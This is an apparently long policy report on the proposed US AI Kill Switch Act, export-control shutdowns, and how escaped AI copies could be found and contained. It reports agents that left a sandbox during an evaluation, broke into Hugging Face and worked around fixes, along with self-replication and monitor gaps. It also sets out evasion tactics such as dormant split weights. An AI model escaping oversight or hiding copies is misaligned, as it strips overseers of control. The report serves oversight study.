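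The department would have 90 days to write the detailed rules through its cyber-defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account, and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company, not the government, would carry out the order on the company's own servers.

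A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

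The last item is far looser than Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Under it, a company could regain control within a minute and still have to report an incident.

Once the secretary of homeland security determines that an incident has occurred and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, he or she can order the company to act. The response must be proportionate. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Inspectors then check that it has. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking does not pause the order. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and nothing in the text stops that court from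 pausing the order.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the highest fine, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of its revenue, and it might pay that for a while to keep a profitable model running. The bill also sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown itself, although the July agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in under 13 hours.

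### Would it have covered the July break-in?

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The July agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. In its first statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, OpenAI said the incident happened "during an internal evaluation". If an internal evaluation counts as structured testing, the company would not have had to report the incident.

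The agents had arguably left the test when they left the sandbox, which supports the opposite reading. The bill defines red-teaming as testing that takes place "in a controlled environment" and simulates real conditions, but OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and they were not a simulation. The sponsors seem to have intended this reading, since the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the break-in as one of two recent incidents that the bill addresses.

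The words "other structured testing" are a problem for the sponsors. The bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, so a badly isolated evaluation could still qualify as another kind of structured test. The sponsors' announcement also refers to a "deployed" model going rogue, and the model behind most of the July attack had never been deployed. OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reasonable case, because the wording favors excluding such an evaluation, although the bill's purpose favors covering it. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

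It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. The bill applies to a company that sells access to "such technology" and earns enough from it. If each model counts as a separate technology, a developer has no duties for an unreleased model, because that model earns nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties.

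But that reading would also exempt nearly every new product. A model launched in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so its developer would have no duties until January 2028, and by then the company might already have replaced the model. Congress would be unlikely to intend this, which is a reason to treat all of a company's models as one technology. The department could decide the matter in its rules, and it should, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released yet.

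The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have made little difference even if the bill had covered the July incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, two weeks before the deadline would have passed on 4 August.

### An order to a company, on four routes

If a model copies itself to a stranger's server, the department can order the developer to stop every copy on the developer's machines, but the stranger's copy will keep running. The server might belong to someone who doesn't know what it is doing and isn't a company that the bill covers. The bill could help slightly earlier, because a model gaining access to its own weights already counts as an incident under the bill, so the department could issue an order before the model copies them. Agents as fast as those in July might leave only a few hours to do that.

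A thief would ignore the order. Theft is also not on the list of incidents, and copying a file does not interfere with a shutdown or involve any action by the model. A developer that found a foreign spy had taken its weights would therefore have no duty under this bill to tell the department, though other laws might require it to.

A company that gives its model away might earn too little from it to meet the revenue test. A cloud company that earned $500 million by running the published model for customers would meet the test, so an order could still shut down the largest services, though private copies would keep running. A strict regulator could also reason that a company can't promise to shut down a model that anyone may download. The rule would then stop the largest developers from publishing weights. The bill does not settle this, but it requires the department to consider how a company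 makes its weights available.

The bill is best suited to cases of dependence. The system is still where its developer put it, so an order covers all of it, and the department must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Moving customers to an older version could keep a hospital open during the shutdown. But these duties fall on the developer, and nothing in the bill would require the hospital to keep staff who can work without the model. Dependence alone is also not an incident that would justify an order.

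Critics doubt the bill for other reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately to resolve a cyber intrusion. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and do no more. He is right on the first point about copies outside the developer's control. Whether his second concern is justified depends on what companies would do without the law. In June, OpenAI's own standard allowed a run to continue after an alert, so an official minimum might have been an improvement.

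### What has happened to the bill?

In late November 2026 the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which gives him a say in what the next House takes up. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on advanced models, but considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president can veto what they pass (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

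A separate kill-switch bill failed to advance in the Senate. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reported that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would largely avoid this problem, because few makers of medical software spend $100 million on computing power.

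The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further in one respect. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could therefore act before any harm occurred, even if the model had no customers. The original text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand, but she has not published new bill text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar Senate draft, which would let the federal government block a model and would override the states' own AI laws.

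### Powers that already exist

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Congress is still debating a similar power. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

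Withdrawal takes a model off the European market, but an American developer that obeyed could keep running it at home. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A July break-in would raise much the same argument in Brussels as in Washington.

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones. In California, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting. California's law handles testing more carefully than Lieu's bill does. It covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, and excludes only those that arise in an evaluation designed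 to provoke such deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials issue an emergency order like the one in the federal bill. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that "reporting is not response". States that want to do more may face federal opposition. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that a bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

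The federal government has so far preferred companies' promises to binding rules. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely focused on safety assessments by internal and external auditors. An auditor might well catch a badly isolated test, but a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law.

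On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published more detailed advice, listing ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents. The document applies to today's agents, but it uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order directed agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

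The agencies count an agent's action as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this excludes anything an outside attacker tricked the agent into doing. The agencies also define a near-miss, which would let companies learn from cases where an agent tried to do something but was blocked.

The practices closely match what went wrong in July. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, route any network access through a monitored gateway, and watch especially for ways to copy weights or run a model unobserved. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its bounds. If a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it, a shutdown policy should apply. Before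 restarting, staff should check that every layer of containment works.

All of this advice is voluntary, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the document creates no new legal duty to report. The US bill would be binding, but Congress has not passed it, and it may exclude the tests that the advice was written for. Making some of the ten practices compulsory would close much of this gap.

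### The model that Washington switched off

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading AI model offline without a kill-switch law. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

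Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 export law lets the department place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department can impose this requirement immediately by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

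Applying export controls to the use of a model was new. A customer in Paris who asks Claude a question receives text, while the weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. The House had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because the model's answers might themselves contain controlled information. An essay in the Harvard Law Review replied that the letter targeted the models and did not mention individual answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

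The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass had produced something that could operate as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. According to S&P Global, Commerce Under Secretary Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

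On 26 June the department let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, and computing power to test them. Fortune reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

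The order took effect within hours because Anthropic was an American company, had the only copies and chose to obey. None of those conditions would hold for an escaped system. Export law is also poorly suited to loss of control, since an agent that wrecks American computers from an American data centre exports nothing. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault. Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set proper standards and a process. Lieu's bill would provide a process, and his office names this case as the other incident that the bill addresses. But the bill would let the secretary issue an order only after an incident, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a risk.

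### Where the law runs out

A car recall works because the maker knows how many cars it sold, public registers show who owns them, the owners want a free repair, and a car can't be driven while it is in the garage. A published model has none of these advantages. Nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded it, and they can rename or alter the file so that it no longer matches the original. Many of them prefer the unrepaired version, and someone who hands over one copy can keep another.

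In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but could not delete the files from people's own computers. A government could go further and make it a crime to run a particular model. Universities and businesses would mostly obey, which would reduce the number of copies in use, but the people most likely to misuse the model would be the least likely to delete it.

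American law also has limited reach abroad. Lieu's bill allows investigations in other countries only where they are "consistent with applicable law", so American officials would usually need the other country's help. Requests between police forces can take months, while a program can move to a new server in minutes. The US government could bar a defiant foreign developer from selling to Americans, but the model would keep running. Authority over a developer has worldwide effect only while the developer holds every copy of the model, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

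Regulators usually learn of an incident from the company that caused it. The bill's 15-day reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of the incident, which can be long after it happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of a security company, lists some recent delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one by Gemini. Even if the false tip had counted as a covered incident, Anthropic could lawfully have reported it as late as 13 October, 87 days after it was sent.

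If the reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for one. Compulsory monitoring, outside auditors and protection for employees who speak up would reduce that temptation. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu supports, has been in committee since May 2025. Requiring victims to report suspicious agents would help too. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

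Finally, legal penalties can't deter the model itself, because it has no money or career to lose and can't go to prison. Developers might train it to respect the law, but then the training would restrain it rather than the penalty. Fines can change what developers, cloud companies and customers do. But fining the developer $20 million a day won't bring back a copy that is already running on someone else's machine, and the prospect of a fine may make the company slower to admit the loss.

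### Before the escape

Defenders of regulation reply that law is most useful before an escape. Similarly, building codes are one reason fewer fires destroy whole streets, even though they don't put fires out. Whichever way a system leaves its developer's control, there is an earlier stage when governments can still tell an identifiable company or customer what to do.

| Route | A rule that could work beforehand | What an order to the developer can do afterwards |
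|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Keep agents away from their weights and from unmonitored networks | Stop the copies on the developer's own machines |
| Theft | Set security standards for weights | Preserve the original for investigators |
| Publication | Require testing and approval before release | Close the developer's own service |
| Dependence | Require backups, and staff who can work without the model | Stop the whole system, along with its users' work |

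The July incident supports this reply. A binding duty to stop unintended activity would have applied in June, when OpenAI's staff let the run continue. After the repair in July, a second duty would have required OpenAI to test the barriers before restarting. OpenAI might still have missed the flaw that the agents used next, but it would have had to look for flaws while the agents were switched off.

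Preventive rules bind only the developers that a government can reach, and somebody has to enforce them. Once a model's weights have been stolen or published, there is also no second chance to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each had a 2% chance of losing a model's weights in any year. The chance that at least one would do so within five years would be about 64%. Rules that cut each developer's annual risk to 0.2% would bring that down to about 10%. A tenfold improvement in security would be a remarkable success for any law, but the government would still need a way to find any copies that got out.

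## Can an escaped system be found and contained?

Governments could probably contain an escaped system that needs data-centre hardware if they found it while few copies existed. Nobody has demonstrated a way to remove a capable system that has spread across ordinary computers. Investigators can look for the resources a system needs to keep running and cut them off, so a system with modest needs is the hardest to stop.

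### What does a system need to survive?

A copy of a model needs compute and, to affect anything outside the building, a network connection. In 2024 METR analysed the threat of future systems that spread by themselves, which it called rogue replication. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that such a system could still be far too weak to cause large-scale harm. Since METR's analysis, a small open-weight model has copied itself across four test machines on three continents, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

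A system that doesn't steal its compute has to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent's income must cover its computing, storage and transaction fees before it can save up for a second copy. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one suitable chip would cost $336 a week, more than the blogging agent earned. Fraud could bring in more, and an agent that breaks into other people's servers pays no rent.

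An agent may not need its own weights. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that it could buy a model's answers from commercial providers, and can currently do so under a false name. Such an agent is easier to stop, because a provider that recognises it can close its account. The agent would then have to find another provider or run its own copy of a model.

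Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. He thinks an AI system operating worldwide would need all five, while fewer might be enough in one region. The factories and robots matter only in the most extreme case, where the system has to manage without people. It would then have to make and install its own replacements for worn-out chips and fallen power lines. Barnett describes chipmaking as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed. A system that hides among a cloud company's customers doesn't need to do this work, because people repair the building and keep the power on without knowing what they are supporting.

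### How much hardware does one copy take?

The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) is that size if each parameter takes one byte. A common version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which makes fourteen chips about the practical minimum.

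Smaller or compressed models need fewer chips. Storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, would cut the minimum to about seven chips. The model that copied itself in the test, Qwen3.6-27B, has about 27 billion parameters, which at one byte each fit on a single chip with memory left over.

The best public estimates of the world's supply of AI chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. They measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", so one newer chip can count as several. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. If those 16 million were all actual H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they could run about 1.1 million copies of the trillion-parameter model. A thousand copies would need 14,000 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of those in operation.

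Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government with the cooperation of their five chief executives could therefore search most of the world's AI hardware. The remaining 29%, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and do not show which country a company's chips are in.

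Electricity use could reveal a large group of copies but probably not a single one. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each. The fourteen chips needed for one copy would draw about 9 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment would bring the total to about 19. That is roughly the average use of fifteen American homes, which would stand out in a bedroom but not in an office block. A thousand copies in one building would draw about 19 megawatts, and the electricity company would certainly know about a customer that large.

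### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher's framework begins once somebody has detected and confirmed an incident. It divides recoverable losses of control into two types. In an *adversarial* case, an AI system is deliberately working against human control. In an *accidental* case, people have lost control even though no person or AI system is trying to take over. This might happen because many AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash.

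Accidents should be handled with circuit breakers, which are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. An accident should end once the systems stop interacting. A circuit breaker that fails should leave everything disconnected.

The right response to an adversary is to escalate in steps. Officials authorise each step deliberately, starting with the least damaging, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. More severe steps need approval from more senior officials. Circuit breakers would be a poor substitute because an adversary could wait until they reset and then start again.

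Gruetzemacher then sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt.

| Class | Scale of the response | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools sent against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at set points |
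| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or closing networks, denying compute, action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency control of compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic harm to the public | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting links across borders |

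His rule is to move up a class when the incident's damage is about as great as the damage the response would do. He doubts that automatic breakers suit most Class 2 cases, because a false alarm could black out a country.

Within the adversarial type, he considers how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A weak system with little access is a nuisance. A capable one still in its self-exfiltration window is dangerous but traceable. A swarm of modest agents spread over cloud servers and home computers is hard to eradicate. In the worst case, the system is both capable and deeply embedded, and it may have money or property and may have prepared for the government's response.

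The framework also covers preparation, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience. Some measures are meant to keep recovery possible. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a coded permission built into their hardware, and power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override. The rest, such as emergency food supplies, would make a shutdown easier to survive. Leaders would then be more willing to order one, and the threat would be more credible to a hostile system.

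Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, which could be a serious problem in the first hours. The July agents, for example, were only trying to pass a test, which sounds like an accident, but they also worked around OpenAI's repairs, as an adversary would. A cautious rule would be to trip the automatic breaker immediately and reset it only after investigators have ruled out resistance.

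### Finding the copies

The simplest way to find a copy is to trace its network address to a machine. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think this could work if a system had reached only a few data centres. They also suggest looking for the system's writing with AI-text detectors or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern the developer builds into a model's output. They say finding all the copies could be effectively impossible if they were running on home computers or a botnet.

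Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about what traces an escaped agent would leave. The specialists considered inhuman speed a poor clue because an agent can easily slow down. They had more confidence in mismatches between skill and purpose, such as an account that uses a spy agency's hacking techniques to sell blog posts. They also favoured watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. This would catch an agent that buys its answers from a provider but could miss one that runs its own weights on a private machine.

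Bollinger and colleagues judge that detecting a system as it copies itself from server to server is hardly feasible from public sources but highly feasible for a regulator with access to cloud companies' data. Even with that access, an escaped agent's use of compute looks much like ordinary automated traffic. A government that waits for an emergency before arranging access will lose time it may need.

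Knowing where the chips are would narrow the search. Barnett and colleagues graded dozens of technical measures by readiness, mainly with a planned halt to AI development in mind, but several of the measures would also help against escaped copies. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that a measure needs significant work, and "low" that it has no working prototype. They describe these grades as preliminary.

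| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Use against escaped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shows who received chips, but not what they run |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Can find undeclared machines, slowly |
| Kill switches and limits at data centres | High | Stop every copy inside, along with lawful work |
| Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer places to hide |
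| Chips that report their own location | Low | Could expose smuggled or moved chips |
| Chips that enforce rules on their use | Low | Could refuse to run an unauthorised model |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Would be needed for small models, at a high cost in privacy |

A trusted server could verify roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Barnett wants such a mechanism to be always on, and the chip to work only if its location is confirmed. The millions of chips already sold without this mechanism would still have to be tracked through sales records, which may not exist for smuggled chips.

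### Cutting them off

If every copy of the system is in a known data centre, the owner of the machines can shut it down with little technical difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government can therefore ask one of those companies to act if the developer hesitates, or if agents have taken over the developer's administrator accounts, as happened in part of OpenAI's research environment on 19 July.

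In 2026, AI companies were building faster ways to shut down their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. The new rule forces a pause when staff are undecided, but it would not have prevented the June mistake, which was a decision to continue.

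Detection is still unreliable, which limits the usefulness of even a one-second shutdown. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. Over ten trials, the monitoring caught eight of them every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

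Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and access keys an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a customer's entire account. The company claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The block would limit what an agent could do on systems that check those keys, but it would not turn off a copy running on a stranger's machine.

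Denying compute means keeping the system from getting new machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance-work websites. They also propose fixing software weaknesses before a system can exploit them, and publicity campaigns asking people not to help a rogue AI. The identity checks would have to cover small customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checks for cloud customers whose use exceeds a set threshold, to control who can train leading models. An escaped copy renting fourteen chips would fall below a threshold designed to catch a customer renting 10,000.

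Businesses that use agents can set limits of their own beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests caps on the number of agents, the resources they use and their total spending. A cap would stop a runaway process early and with little effort, but only while the agents are still on systems the business controls.

A stronger measure would be to build the control into the chip. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that would stop working if the authorities refused to renew their operating licence, even if criminals had hidden them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip. A chip would stop only when its licence expired, so if licences were renewed monthly, a copy could run for up to a month after officials decided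 to stop it. Whoever controlled the licences could also switch off the chips that many hospitals and banks rely on, which would make the licensing office a target.

### Can removal outpace copying?

Some invented numbers show what a containment campaign has to achieve. Suppose an escaped system has 1,000 copies, and the number doubles every two days when nobody interferes. This is a growth rate of about 0.35 a day. If responders remove copies at a constant rate, the number after *t* days is:

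copies = 1,000 × e^((growth rate − removal rate) × *t*)

At a removal rate of 0.30 a day, any given copy has about a 26% chance of being removed within a day, and at 0.50 a day the chance is about 39%.

| Removal rate per day | Net change per day | Copies after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.05 | About 9,500 |
| 0.50 | −0.15 | About 1 |

At the lower rate, responders would delete thousands of copies and could report progress every day, but the number of copies would still double every two weeks. If responders deleted none, the copies would need all the world's AI chips within about 20 days, so growth would have to slow before then.

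Denying compute can be as valuable as removing copies. If identity checks and software repairs halved the daily growth rate from 0.35 to 0.175, a daily removal rate of 0.30, otherwise too low, would cut 1,000 copies to about one in 55 days. Delay prolongs the clean-up because the copies keep multiplying. With removal at 0.50 and growth at 0.35, each day's delay in starting adds more than two days to the clean-up.

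"About one copy" is also an average. If copying and removal happen at random, with removal at the higher rate, there is a 30% chance that at least one copy remains on day 45, and the chance doesn't fall to 1% until about day 69. Officials under pressure to reconnect the network would find it hard to defend waiting those extra weeks, because they would see no sign of the system for most of that time.

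The model's assumption that every copy is equally easy to remove is too optimistic. Cooperative cloud companies would delete their copies in the first days, and the remaining copies would be in hostile countries and private basements, where they are harder to remove. The removal rate would therefore fall over time, while the system might be learning how to avoid detection. However, doubling every two days would be hard for a system that needs fourteen expensive chips per copy, and slower growth would help the responders.

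### When is it safe to lift the controls?

Even after the visible copies have stopped, dormant ones may remain. Gruetzemacher describes an adversary that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program to read the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles and restarts the model. The revived system might run very slowly across so many devices, but it would have learned from its first attempt and could look for better hardware.

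Hiding a model in pieces across many devices would take a lot of preparation. A one-terabyte model divides into 1,000 pieces of one gigabyte, each about the size of a film file. To survive a clean-up that reached nine in ten devices, the system would have to store at least ten times as much data as the original, which would take more than 10,000 devices at one piece each. A simpler danger is a copy on a single disconnected hard drive, since an ordinary drive can hold the entire model and no network search will find it.

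Officials also cannot easily prove that no copies remain. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen computers with a perfect test and found no trace of the system, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one computer in 1,000 was affected. Among 100 million computers, that would still allow for almost 100,000 affected ones. It is similarly hard to prove that a developer has deleted its own files. Barnett explains that training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many earlier versions, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company might delete everything and still be unable to convince a foreign government that it had.

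Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" so that technicians can examine them before restoring full service. He also discusses a "hunter/killer" AI, which Vermeer proposed to search for a rogue system and destroy it. He thinks such an AI would be more useful for neutralization than for containment, because it can't immediately cut off what a rogue system needs to keep running. It would also probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, so building it would repeat the original risk. The surest method is to replace the affected computers and network equipment, or to leave some controls in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had already been close to existential.

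### The Conficker worm

Defenders have contained a program on millions of machines before. The computer worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the previous month, since many people had not installed the fix. Each infected computer checked a list of 250 new web addresses every day for instructions from the worm's creators. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked out the lists in advance and took over the addresses first. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders persuaded registries around the world to block those too.

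The campaign largely kept the worm's creators from using their network of hijacked computers, but it did not remove the worm from them. Hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it a decade later. In Gruetzemacher's terms, this was containment without neutralization, which was tolerable because the remaining copies did little without instructions.

An escaped AI system would be easier to find than the Conficker worm in one way. Conficker was a tiny file that could run on almost any Windows computer, whereas each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs a rack of specialised chips. Splitting the model among home computers would slow it down badly, because they would have to exchange data over the internet for every word it produced.

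But blocking instructions to an escaped AI system would not contain it, because each copy can decide what to do without them. Conficker's authors also had to write a new version whenever the defenders closed a route, while an AI agent can look for another route immediately.

A small but capable model would be the hardest case, since it could spread over home computers as the worm did and still change its own methods. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread so widely. They suggest investigating approaches such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

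## What would the most drastic measures achieve?

No drastic measure that experts have studied would reliably destroy an AI system that had spread around the world, and each could leave people less able to fight whatever survived. In the main study, a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer examined three measures: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and software built to fight the rogue system. He chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice.

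Vermeer assumes an emergency in which gentler measures, such as isolating particular data centres, are no longer enough. The rogue AI in his scenario controls key systems, can act in the physical world, can survive without human maintenance and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he considers an extinction-level disaster unlikely but thinks governments should prepare for a loss of control.

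### A nuclear pulse from space

In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away. A government using such a pulse against a rogue AI would be trying to wreck the computers, network equipment and power supplies the AI runs on.

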